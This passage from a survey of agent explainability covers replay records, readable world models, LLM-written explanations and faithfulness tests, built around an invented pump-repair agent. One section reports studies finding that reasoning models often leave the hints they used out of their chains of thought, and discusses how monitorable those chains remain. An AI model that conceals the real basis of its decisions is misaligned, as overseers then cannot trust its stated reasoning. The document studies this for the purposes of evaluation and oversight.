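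Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, apply the same idea of replacement to an agent's memory, in a benchmark whose underlying facts are triples. They measure the agent's accuracy three times: with its own memory, with perfect retrieval from that memory, and with the relevant passages taken directly from the original conversations. If accuracy rises at the second measurement, that suggests a fault in retrieval. A further rise at the third suggests a fault in what the agent stored. Errors that remain come from how the LLM uses the facts. They say the result indicates which stage needs repair, but don't claim that it divides the blame exactly. For the pump, this method would distinguish a heat limit that the LLM never stored from one that the agent stored but failed to find.

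None of these agents combines a knowledge graph with a world model and a learned utility. The same replacements should work on a combined agent that plans at decision time, but an engineer would need an independent standard for each part: the manual for the triple, failure records for the prediction and the factory's own judgement for the costs.

### What to save for a replay

An engineer can run these tests on a past decision only if the agent saved enough to repeat it. The record of the February repair would need the following:

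| Saved item | For the February repair | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Sensor readings, including 85 °C, and any latent state | Starts the replay from the same point |
| Graph snapshot | The whole graph as it was that day | Lets the engineer delete a fact and repeat the search |
| Retrieved facts | Triple no. 4127 and the others, in order | Shows which facts the world model received |
| Model versions and settings | World model, utility model and any LLM | Keeps later updates from changing the result |
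| Random seeds | The seed and the current position in the random sequence | Reproduces the same rollouts |
| Options and rollouts | Repair and wait, with all predicted futures | Shows which alternatives the agent compared |
| Scores | −4 and −6, split into production, parts and safety | Confirms that the replay matches |

The position in the random sequence is easy to forget. A seed determines the whole sequence, but a running program has already used part of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state several times with the same seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20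 per cent of the time. Saving the position as well made every copy match the original.

An engineer would have missed this fault by comparing replays only with one another, or by checking only the final result, which was the same in every run. The experiment used a fixed set of rules to choose actions. If an LLM hosted by another company chose them instead, an exact replay might be impossible, and the engineer would have to repeat both versions of the decision many times and compare how often each action occurs.

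Even an accurate replay needs a control, because an agent may do better on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, asked 13 LLMs to read the records of 62 failed office tasks and propose one replacement action for each. They restored the state before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times for each replacement. From the resulting success rate, they subtracted the success rate of five runs that repeated the agent's own action. The best LLM's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but for five of the tasks, none of the 13 LLMs proposed a replacement that worked. The test identifies a step where a correction helps, but that may not be the step that first caused the failure, and the test doesn't identify which part of the agent made the mistake.

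Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated office completely, but the factory can't put the old seal back to see what would have happened if it had waited. A replay of the pump decision can therefore show what the agent would have chosen, but not whether that choice would have turned out better.

The result also depends on when the replay starts. Suppose the heat-limit triple had already led the agent to slow the pump down in January. If the engineer removes the triple only at the February decision, the pump is still running slowly, so the test measures the triple's direct effect on that decision. To include the effect through the slower pump, the engineer would have to start the replay in January and simulate the weeks in between.

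Raza and colleagues propose a standard record for agents, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan with rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, the inputs and outputs of any tools, any safety rules or fairness checks that the decision triggered, signatures with timestamps, and an estimate of the energy and computation used. A program checks the packet before the agent's output goes out. It alerts a person if a signature is missing, the evidence has changed, or the plan doesn't match the recorded steps closely enough.

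For the pump, the signatures and the rejected alternatives would be worth adding to a replay record. The signatures would let an auditor confirm that nobody had edited the file after an accident. But the packet would not be enough to replay the decision. The published example has no fields for model versions, random seeds, rollouts or scores, and it identifies the evidence by hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. An auditor can use a hash to detect that a stored graph has changed, but not to rebuild the graph. The check that the plan matches the recorded steps is also weaker than a perturbation test, because an agent can follow a plan for reasons that the plan doesn't mention. Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet in a working system. It would be sensible to keep the full replay record in storage and put its hash in the packet.

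The European Union's AI Act will make some records and explanations compulsory, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The trade association Leaseurope gives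 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products. The delay covers Articles 12 and 13, but it is less clear whether it covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter. An agent that schedules repairs for an ordinary factory pump would probably not count as high-risk unless it served as a safety component. Even for a pump in a public water supply, Article 86 would not give anyone a right to an explanation, because it excludes critical infrastructure.

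## Agents designed to be readable

Testing an agent after a decision can take thousands of model runs, and a replay can be no more accurate or complete than the record the agent saved. A developer can instead build the agent so that people can read the state it works from. The readable part explains a decision only if the agent uses it to choose, and some designs ensure this much better than others.

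### How HEX-RL explains its moves

HEX-RL, the text-adventure agent from 2022, is the closest early example. It builds its knowledge graph by asking fixed questions, such as "What am I carrying?", whereas AriGraph lets an LLM write whatever triples it finds in the text. ALBERT, a small language model that Peng and colleagues trained on questions about text games, answers HEX-RL's questions from the game's latest description. Each answer becomes a node and its question determines the relation, so answering "egg" to the carrying question adds a triple such as (player, has, egg).

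The system sorts the current facts into four subgraphs: attributes of objects, objects the player has, objects in the room, and other information such as location. A neural network encodes these as vectors, and the policy receives the sum

state = q + α₁·g₁ + α₂·g₂ + α₃·g₃ + α₄·g₄

Here q combines the game's text with the full graph, and each g is an encoded subgraph. The network calculates attention weights α for every node in a subgraph, and these weights control how much of that subgraph enters the sum. Actor-critic training adjusts the whole network to collect more reward.

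To explain an action, the system picks the nodes with the most attention and puts their triples into sentence templates. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest in the game Zork, the explanation is "egg is interactable". This is true, but it doesn't tell a reader what the egg is for. HEX-RL therefore also produces longer explanations that link an action to later steps:

1. The trained agent plays hundreds of games, and the system saves every step.
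2. A statistical model estimates how likely each step is, given that another step occurs. If every game in which the agent opens the egg also includes taking it, the system treats taking the egg as a requirement for opening it. It works backwards from the end of the game to build a chain of such requirements.
3. A language model trained on games played by people removes steps that a human player would be unlikely to connect.
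4. A last filter keeps steps that share an object or a place with the action, earn a reward, or have a very high or low critic value.

For climbing the tree in Zork, the result is that the agent needs this action to take the egg.

Peng and colleagues tested the short explanations on 40 people, most of whom didn't know the games. Each person compared ten pairs of explanations. In each pair, one explanation came from the graph and the other consisted of the words in the game's text that had received the most attention. People preferred the graph explanations on all three questions, which asked whether an explanation increased their confidence in the agent's choice, resembled human thinking and helped them understand the choice. The three answers were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so they may largely reflect a single overall impression. Some people who preferred the other explanations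 found the graph sentences robotic.

In a separate comparison, people rated the long explanations about the same as the short ones on most questions, but better for understanding the agent's actions in light of its goal. Two more studies with 30 people each found that adding the third and fourth steps above improved the explanations.

These studies measured plausibility. Peng and colleagues did not remove the attended triples to see whether the agent would still take the egg. They found that many unsatisfactory explanations came from errors in extracting the graph, or from actions that depended on something the fixed questions don't cover. If the reason for an action was outside the graph, the system would still have presented the most attended triples as the explanation.

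### What attention leaves out

Attention is uncertain evidence of why HEX-RL's policy chose an action, because the term q in the state formula already contains the game's text and the full graph. A fact can therefore reach the policy without going through the weighted subgraphs. For example, the policy could take the egg because of the word "egg" in the text, even though the triple about the egg gets the attention.

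An attention weight also gives only part of a node's contribution, because the network multiplies the weight by the node's vector. Suppose one node has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1. Their contributions have lengths of 0.06 and 0.2, so the node with less attention adds more to the state. Even the larger contribution may not affect the agent's decision if the policy's output doesn't depend on the state in that vector's direction. A perturbation test would show whether a triple affects the decision, provided the engineer deleted it from the full graph and the text as well as from the subgraph.

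The long explanations can present a step the agent always takes as one the game requires. If the trained agent always walks past the mailbox before opening the egg, the estimated probability is again 1, although the mailbox has nothing to do with the egg. The later filters may catch this case, but they check whether a connection is plausible, not whether one step requires the other. Even a correct requirement, like the causal chains from StarCraft, describes the game more than the agent.

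### World models written as rules

An agent can also store its predictions as rules that a person can read. The LLM agent in *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) uses a causal hypergraph as its world model. Each edge in this graph is an if-then rule that can connect several conditions to a conclusion. For the invented pump, a rule might be that a seal is in danger if it runs above 80 °C *and* the liquid is water. This rule keeps the qualifier "for water", which a single triple about the heat limit would lose.

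The agent tries to learn a rule when an action has an unexpected result, such as getting hurt when it walks up to a fire to grab a coin. It searches its memory for an occasion when the same action had the expected result, and lists the facts present only in the unexpected case. If there is exactly one, such as the fire, the agent treats it as the cause and tries to generalise it into a rule about harmful things. This procedure is careful and suits a game, but two days in a factory will almost never differ in only one recorded fact. The comparison also can't identify an absence, such as a lack of lubricant, as the cause unless the agent records it as a fact.

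An LLM proposes sub-goals, and a second network, a neural theorem prover, checks them against the agent's rules. The prover works backwards from a sub-goal through the rules to known facts, then returns a score and the path it took. A person can read the path and see, for example, that the agent rejected a plan because fire is harmful and harmful things cause damage. Shahid and Rothe describe the check as a provable guarantee that a plan is valid under the agent's rules. This claim seems too strong, because the prover matches symbols by the similarity of their vectors and can partly match two different symbols, so the proof looks more exact than the calculation behind it. The LLM's reasons for proposing the plan also remain hidden.

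The agent played ten quests in a game that Shahid and Rothe built to test new combinations of familiar things. These are averages over four LLMs:

| Version | Quests completed | Completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 60.0% |
| Without the prover | 91.7% | 22.5% |
| Without learning new rules | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| LLM agent without a lasting world model | 75.0% | 3.3% |

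The learned rules clearly matter, and the prover mainly saves the agent from having to learn by failing. However, the plain LLM agent had no lasting model of what it had learned, so the table shows the benefit of remembering more than the benefit of readable rules. An agent that kept its lessons as ordinary notes would have been a fairer comparison.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, made a fairer comparison in a setting close to the pump. Their agent repairs hidden faults in simulated factories, using old maintenance records. An LLM turns the records into rules about types of machine, and the system stores each rule with the records that support it. When something breaks, the LLM proposes hypotheses about the fault, each with conditions that should hold if it is right. A program without an LLM then compares the conditions with the current readings:

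- If any reading contradicts a condition, the hypothesis is refuted.
- If the readings satisfy every condition, it is confirmed.
- Otherwise it stays open.

In factories, the agent can order a repair only based on a confirmed hypothesis, so a technician can look up the hypothesis, the readings that support it and the records behind the rule. But the program only approves or blocks what the LLM proposes, so the technician can see why a repair was allowed but not why the LLM preferred it to another allowed repair. A confirmed hypothesis can also be wrong, and the agent made an average of 1.6 to 2.4 unsuccessful repairs per fault, depending on the size of the factory.

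In the largest factories, OntoAct fixed 90 per cent of faults. An agent that retrieved the same records as plain text fixed 40 per cent, and one that wrote its rules in ordinary sentences fixed 65 per cent. The second agent's rules were readable too, so OntoAct's lead over it probably comes from checking the rules before acting. Rules can also hurt performance. NeSyC, an earlier system that checks actions against learned logic programs, fixed no faults. On Mars, the Minecraft-like test on which WALL-E 2.0 did well, Lee and colleagues found that NeSyC had learned conditions so strict that it kept waiting instead of acting.

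The Mars results also suggest that readable rules are worth having when the world does not work as usual. In seven worlds with altered rules, OntoAct scored 15.9 per cent on average and a plain LLM agent scored 8.0 per cent. In the unaltered world, the plain agent scored slightly higher, at 31.9 per cent against 29.7 per cent, so an LLM's general knowledge seems to be enough when the world works as usual. The samples are small, with five episodes per world.

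### Combining rules with a neural prediction

OntoAct's rules can block an action, but rules can also adjust a prediction. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, an LLM gives each possible next state i a probability p, and a set of short Python functions scores the same states. Most functions return 0 unless their conditions apply. The system picks the state with the highest value of

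log p(i) + γ · (w₁·e₁(i) + w₂·e₂(i) + …)

where e is a function's score, normally between −1 and 1, and w is its weight. The factor γ is 1 plus the gap between the LLM's highest and lowest log-probabilities. As a result, a function with a weight of 1 that scores one state a full point above another always outweighs the LLM's preference between the two, unless other functions disagree.

The sum is a useful explanation because it contains everything that went into the choice. An engineer can see whether the LLM or a function decided the prediction, and can read the function. The LLM's own probabilities remain unexplained. If the agent instead passed the functions' results to the LLM as text, an engineer couldn't be sure that they affected the prediction, because the LLM can ignore them. When Zhao and colleagues tried this approach, modelled on WALL-E 2.0, average accuracy was 49.0 per cent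 with one small LLM and 56.5 per cent with another. Adding the scores directly gave 82.7 and 83.7 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the rules and the LLM separately, which gives an unusually direct measure of what a fully readable world model would lose. The figures are the percentages of multiple-choice questions about the next state that each version answered correctly:

| Test | LLM | Rules alone | LLM alone | Both |
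|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 54.7 | 61.7 | 68.3 |
| Science experiments | Qwen, 4 billion | 58.4 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| Online shopping | Llama | 91.5 | 45.9 | 92.2 |
| Online shopping | Qwen | 90.8 | 46.1 | 92.6 |
| Crafting game | Llama | 81.2 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| Crafting game | Qwen | 77.0 | 85.1 | 88.4 |

Removing the LLM would lower the score by less than 2 points on the shopping site, where pages follow strict rules, and by about 13 points in the science experiments. For a pump, the drop would probably fall in between, since a rule can easily capture a heat limit but not the sound of a worn bearing.

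A rule can be wrong even when it is easy to read and the program runs. In *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), teams of LLM agents wrote world models in a standard planning language from descriptions in English. With GPT-4.1 mini, 93.1 per cent of the models passed the checks for valid code. But their F1 scores against reference models were only 63.7 for the conditions under which an action is possible and 68.2 for its effects, though some mismatches may be harmless differences in wording.

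None of these designs fits the pump agent directly. A system that picks the most likely next state would predict that the pump holds, with or without the heat-limit triple. OntoAct's three verdicts don't express a 30 per cent risk either. The pump agent would need rules that output probabilities.

### Answers beside the decision and answers inside it

Developers can also leave the network's inner state unreadable and train extra modules to answer questions. *Interpretable by Design* (Zakershahrak, 2025) describes such a network, built for robots in simple grid worlds. One module marks every square the robot can reach within a given number of steps. Others give the path to a goal, compare two goals or choose the action. All the modules share the layers that process the grid, and the user's question affects which features a module receives.

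When Zakershahrak trained the network only to answer questions, the predicted set of reachable squares overlapped with the true set by 99 per cent. But the correct answers used in training came from the rules of the grid world, not from the robot's behaviour. The module therefore predicts which squares the robot *could* reach, rather than where its policy would take it or why. The module that chooses actions doesn't receive the other modules' answers, so a similar module for the pump might correctly predict that the seal could reach 95 °C before the next inspection, while the policy orders the repair for some other reason.

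The question-only network also illustrates this gap. It could describe its world well but earned only 0.31 in reward, compared with 0.89 for a network trained only to act. Zakershahrak sees this as a fundamental difference between the knowledge needed for answering and for acting. A simpler explanation is that nobody trained the question-only network to collect reward.

In a self-driving system from MIT and the vehicle company Motional, the explanations are part of the decision, unlike the answers of Zakershahrak's modules. According to MIT News' September 2026 announcement, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the engineers insert a module called CW-Net into the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. The module converts the network's internal state into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must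 use to choose the path. Tomov (2026) likewise writes in Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that the final stage acts only on the concepts.

This means the concepts affect the planned path, but their names could still be wrong. A number labelled "close to cyclist" might also rise for a pedestrian with a pushchair. The engineers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes, which should make such errors less common. An engineer could test this name by checking whether the scenes where the concept is active contain a cyclist.

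Road tests showed how the concepts can correct a plausible but wrong explanation. A test car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist. Tomov reports that a separate safety system had applied the brakes. The driver rightly became more careful near cyclists. The case also shows that an explanation built into one component can miss causes elsewhere in the system. CW-Net could show that the planner had ignored the cyclist, but not why the car braked. Similarly, if a fixed safety rule could shut down the pump at 90 °C, an explanation of the agent's scores would miss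 that rule.

### What readability costs

Some researchers argue that agents can be readable without performing worse. Peng and colleagues make this claim for HEX-RL, which they tested on nine text games. The table gives the average share of the maximum score at the end of training, and the same figure for the best scores:

| Agent | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no graph | 22.6% | 25.9% |
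| Q*BERT, a similar graph without the four weighted subgraphs | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| HEX-RL | 27.2% | 33.9% |
| HEX-RL with extra reward for finding new facts | 28.2% | 35.8% |

The graph seems to help, since all the agents with one beat the text-only agent. The comparison with Q*BERT is a better test of the parts that HEX-RL needs for its explanations. The better version of HEX-RL scored 2.6 points lower than Q*BERT on average and 0.9 points higher at its best. It was clearly better on one game, worse on two and about equal on six, so "little or no loss" is a fair description of the results.

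The drawback is clearer in Zakershahrak's network, which earned a reward of 0.82 when trained for questions and control together, against 0.89 for control alone. The extra modules also added about 40 per cent more parameters. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving ability differs by less than 1 per cent from that of leading systems. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that developed CW-Net, and the road tests used an experimental planner with known gaps.

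The claim is therefore reasonably well supported when a readable part works alongside a neural network, but much weaker when the readable part works alone, as the results for rules without an LLM show. The large gains of AGEL-Comp and OntoAct don't prove that readability itself improves performance, because those agents also remember more or check their actions before taking them.

Performance scores also don't measure the work people put into these systems. Engineers had to label the driving scenes for CW-Net, and OntoAct needs a predefined list of the types of things and relations its rules can use. HEX-RL can explain an action only with the kinds of fact its designers thought to ask about. A factory would have to do similar work for its pumps, and repeat some of it when it bought a new type.

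In the invented pump example, a readable world model could lead to an unnecessary repair. Suppose the model has one rule, that the chance of failure is 0.05 up to 80 °C and 0.30 above it. A neural model might learn from sensor data that the risk rises gradually and is 0.12 at 81 °C. If the neural model is right, waiting at 81 °C has an expected cost of 0.12 × 20 = 2.4, but the agent with the rule orders a repair that costs 4, which is 1.6 more. At 85 °C both models predict 0.30, so the rule causes no loss. A technician who reads the rule can also see that the risk jumps sixfold at 80 °C, doubt that a real seal behaves this way, and ask the engineer to add a step in between.

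## Explanations written by a language model

A technician who asks why the agent ordered a repair would probably rather read two sentences than a rule or a table of scores. An LLM can write those sentences from the agent's decision log. It can also choose which explanation method to run, or summarise how the agent behaves over many episodes. But an LLM's explanation can be just as fluent when the reason it gives played no part in the decision, so someone has to check the text against how the agent actually decided.

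### Retelling logged numbers

In the simplest arrangement, an LLM receives a record of what the agent did and puts it into words. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) generates explanations from only the agent's states and actions, and in user studies these were as helpful as a human expert's.

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, added feature attributions to the prompt because states and actions don't show which inputs influenced the agent's action. Feature attributions estimate how much each input contributed. The prompt also described the physical effect of each action and listed common mistakes. They tested seven LLMs on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft.

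Human experts gave each explanation 0 to 2 points for soundness, meaning that it got the physics and the agent's goal right. They gave another 0 to 2 points for fidelity, meaning that it mentioned the inputs with the highest attributions. The study compared a plain prompt with two improvements. One was a search in which an LLM criticised, rewrote and rated its own explanation over four rounds. The other was extra training on 500 good explanations for each task. These are the average soundness scores for the spacecraft:

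| LLM | Plain prompt | With search | With extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

A typical mistake was to claim that an engine corrected a tilt that it made worse. DeepSeek R1 rarely made such mistakes and o1-preview made none, so current LLMs can probably describe tasks this simple correctly. The fidelity score compares the text with the attributions and not with the agent, so if the attribution method overrates an input, an LLM gets full marks for repeating the error. Better LLMs won't remove this weakness. For the invented pump agent, it would be safer to give the LLM the two scores, −4 and −6, and the results of perturbation tests.

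An LLM's explanation may also describe what usually happens in such a task instead of what the log shows. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs to explain 44 failed landings in the same spacecraft game. They then disguised the game by removing its name and reversing the order of the numbers. GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's explanations of the disguised game were less correct but scored as high or higher for helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure.

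The researchers consider this a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on memory. That may be right, but the disguise also made the numbers harder to interpret, which could cause mistakes by itself. GPT-5 also scored the explanations, including its own. Still, an LLM trained on thousands of maintenance reports might blame the pump's problem on a worn bearing because worn bearings are a common reason for repairs.

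### Choosing and running explanation tools

A technician may not know whether a question calls for a rollout, a reward breakdown or a perturbation test. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that makes this choice. It gives an LLM, GPT-4.1 by default, five roles:

- The coordinator reads the user's question and picks a tool.
- The coder writes program code if the tool needs it, for example an alternative way of controlling the pumps.
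- The evaluator checks whether the code does what the user asked for.
- The debugger analyses errors and tells the coder how to fix them.
- The explainer describes the results in words.

The tools can estimate which inputs mattered, split the expected reward by type and by time, or simulate an alternative. Kim and colleagues tested them on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks, where a trained policy sets the voltage of two pumps to keep two of the tanks at their target levels. A user could ask what would happen with a fixed voltage, a simple on-off controller or more cautious behaviour. For cautious behaviour, the system computes

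new action = previous new action + α × (policy's action − previous new action)

With α at 0.3, each voltage moves only 30 per cent of the way from the previous one to the policy's choice.

The coordinator picked the right type of tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions when its prompt included examples, and for 96.6 per cent without them. Most of its mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. The debugger clearly reduced the number of failed attempts at writing an alternative controller. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

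Kim and colleagues tested the explainer much less rigorously. They discussed a few of its explanations and judged them accurate, but did not count errors or run a user study. The explainer's prompt also includes an instruction to relate the results to a description of the plant. This makes the text more useful to an engineer, but it also lets the LLM add reasons that no tool has calculated.

### Summarising many episodes

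Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present SySLLM, which describes an agent's general behaviour instead of a single decision. For an agent in a small grid game, it works as follows:

1. The trained agent plays 50 episodes.
2. A program turns every observation and action into a short description, for instance that the agent is facing a locked door.
3. An LLM reads the descriptions and the rewards and writes several candidate summaries. If the record is too long, it summarises parts of the record first and then combines them.
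4. The system represents the candidates as vectors and picks one at a middling distance from their average, as a compromise between general and specific summaries.

To check the content of SySLLM's summaries, people with experience of training such agents watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84 per cent of the experts' points, and the experts supported 84 per cent of SySLLM's points, with half credit for partial matches. All the experts rejected SySLLM's claim that one agent frequently checked for walls. The comparison is useful for finding invented behaviour, but the experts, like the LLM, had only observed the agent, so they could be wrong about its reasons in the same way.

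In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred SySLLM's written summaries to videos of the agent's most important moments. The participants then saw one of the two kinds of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. They did better than guessing with either kind, with no significant difference between the two. For one of the three agents, people who had read the written summary were significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate.

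One participant liked that the summary explained why the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random. But the LLM was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was inferred. The 75.5 per cent probably measures mostly how plausible the reasons were, rather than whether they were faithful to the policy, because neither the readers nor the LLM had examined it.

### What reasoning models leave out

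In AriGraph and WALL-E 2.0, an LLM takes part in the decision itself, but the reasoning it writes may not fully explain that decision. Many recent LLMs are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, added hints to exam questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

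In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints they used. They acknowledged hints from their own earlier answers least often, 35.5 per cent of the time. If the pump agent's LLM can see its prediction from last week, it might repeat that prediction and cite only the manual.

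A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a technician who reads only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. Young notes that three methods of classifying the text gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. This variation is too small to account for the difference between the best and worst models.

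The difficulty of the task also matters. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that all of them concealed some simple hints. They mostly mentioned hints that took some computation to use, though one model was a clear exception. A chain of thought may therefore be more informative about a long calculation of the pump's risk than about a simple comparison of 85 with 80, which a model can make without writing anything down.

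A chain of thought can look complete and still may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites probing research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning. Explanations can also change between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should account for this instead of relying on a single run.

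### Tying every sentence to the log

One way to check a written explanation is to require a log entry for every sentence. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of LLM agents that act on somebody's behalf, includes a judge that works like this. The judge, itself an LLM, assesses each stated reason separately and may use only the information that the reason cites. A true statement with the wrong citation therefore fails. For the invented pump, the check might produce this table:

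| Sentence in the explanation | Log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The seal was at 85 °C. | Sensor reading | Supported |
| Its heat limit is 80 °C. | Triple no. 4127 | Supported |
| Without this limit, the agent would have waited. | Perturbation test: the margin falls from 2 to −3 | Supported |
| The seal has begun to harden. | None | Delete |

An ordinary program can compare the numbers, but comparing the meaning of sentences usually takes a person or another LLM. LLM judges are less reliable than their overall scores suggest. Belouadah and colleagues had three LLMs vote on the soundness of 198 explanations. The vote matched the human score in 76 per cent of cases, but 75 per cent of the explanations were fully sound, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well. The LLMs recognised only 66 per cent of the unsound explanations. They also overrated fluent explanations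 that were partly correct and partly vague.

A supported sentence can still be irrelevant, like one about the pump's age. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter standard: an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. This also catches omissions. If the safety cost was necessary for the repair and the LLM mentioned only the heat limit, the explanation would fail even though a log entry supported every sentence. An engineer can apply this standard by running a perturbation test on each likely factor and giving the results to the LLM before it writes.

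### Predicting the next action from the text

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, it should help a reader predict what the agent will do when the situation changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose a reader predicts the pump agent's choice in 20 altered situations, getting 14 right without the explanation and 17 with it. The gain is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the reader's errors.

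Mayne and colleagues tested 18 LLMs that explained their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other LLMs read the explanations and predicted the first models' answers in similar cases. The explanations improved these predictions by 11 to 37 per cent, so they contained information about how the models decide. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, citing a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

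A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other LLMs that had given the same answer, even when the other LLMs were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to self-knowledge. An LLM that describes the pump agent from outside has no such knowledge, so it depends entirely on the log.

The altered situations must distinguish between the possible reasons, for example a hot seal and summer weather. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to design such tests. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating LLM renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused the error.

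The investigating LLM also writes an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say these explanations are often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases, so they base their scores only on the measured effects of the edits. They also gave an LLM three tools for reading a model's internal states and asked it to predict the effects of edits. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

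### Building a second agent from the explanation

A more demanding check is to build an agent that follows the explanation and compare it with the original. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021) does this for agents that balance a pole on a cart. The paper describes each state with simple statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and records how often the agent chose each action in each state. The result is a policy graph, with states as nodes and actions as edges.

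The graph can be used to predict what the agent will do in a given state. It can also be used to explain why the agent didn't take a different action, by finding a similar state where the agent usually takes that action and reporting how the two states differ. To test these predictions and explanations, Climent and colleagues built a second agent that looks up its current state in the graph and takes the original agent's most common action there.

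The first version used 10 statements, and the second agent often dropped the pole. The researchers concluded that the statements couldn't describe a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving. They added two statements for this case, and the second agent then did about as well as the original:

| How the agent chose its actions | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 78.65% |
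| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Random mix of the original policy and the graph | 72.95% |
| Random mix of the original policy and random actions | 5.54% |

The two agents still moved the cart differently in individual runs, with a correlation of only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph explains the general strategy but may not explain every instance precisely. For a single repair order, an engineer should therefore compare the agents' actions in each state as well as their overall success.

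An LLM's explanation of the pump agent could go through the same test. A programmer, or an LLM acting as TalkToAgent's coder, would turn the text into a rule and run it on recorded sensor readings. If the agent waits in 950 of 1,000 cases, a rule that always waits would agree with it 95 per cent of the time, so the engineer has to count agreement on the 50 repairs separately.

### When the same model extracts the facts and explains them

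An explanation can pass all these checks and still mislead the technician. Suppose again that the manual's 80 °C limit applies only to water and this pump moves oil, for which the limit is 120 °C. The LLM overlooks the liquids and stores (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C). The agent then orders a needless repair, and the same LLM writes the explanation:

> The seal is running at 85 °C, above the manufacturer's limit of 80 °C. Heat at this level hardens a seal and causes leaks, so the agent ordered a repair before the next inspection.

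The first sentence matches the log. A reader could correctly predict from the text that the agent would wait at 75 °C, and a second agent built from the text would order the same repair. The explanation is faithful because the triple produced the decision. But the triple is wrong for this pump, and the LLM has made it more convincing by mentioning the manufacturer and adding a believable account of how heat damages seals. Checking every sentence might remove the remark about hardening, but it would leave the false limit in place.

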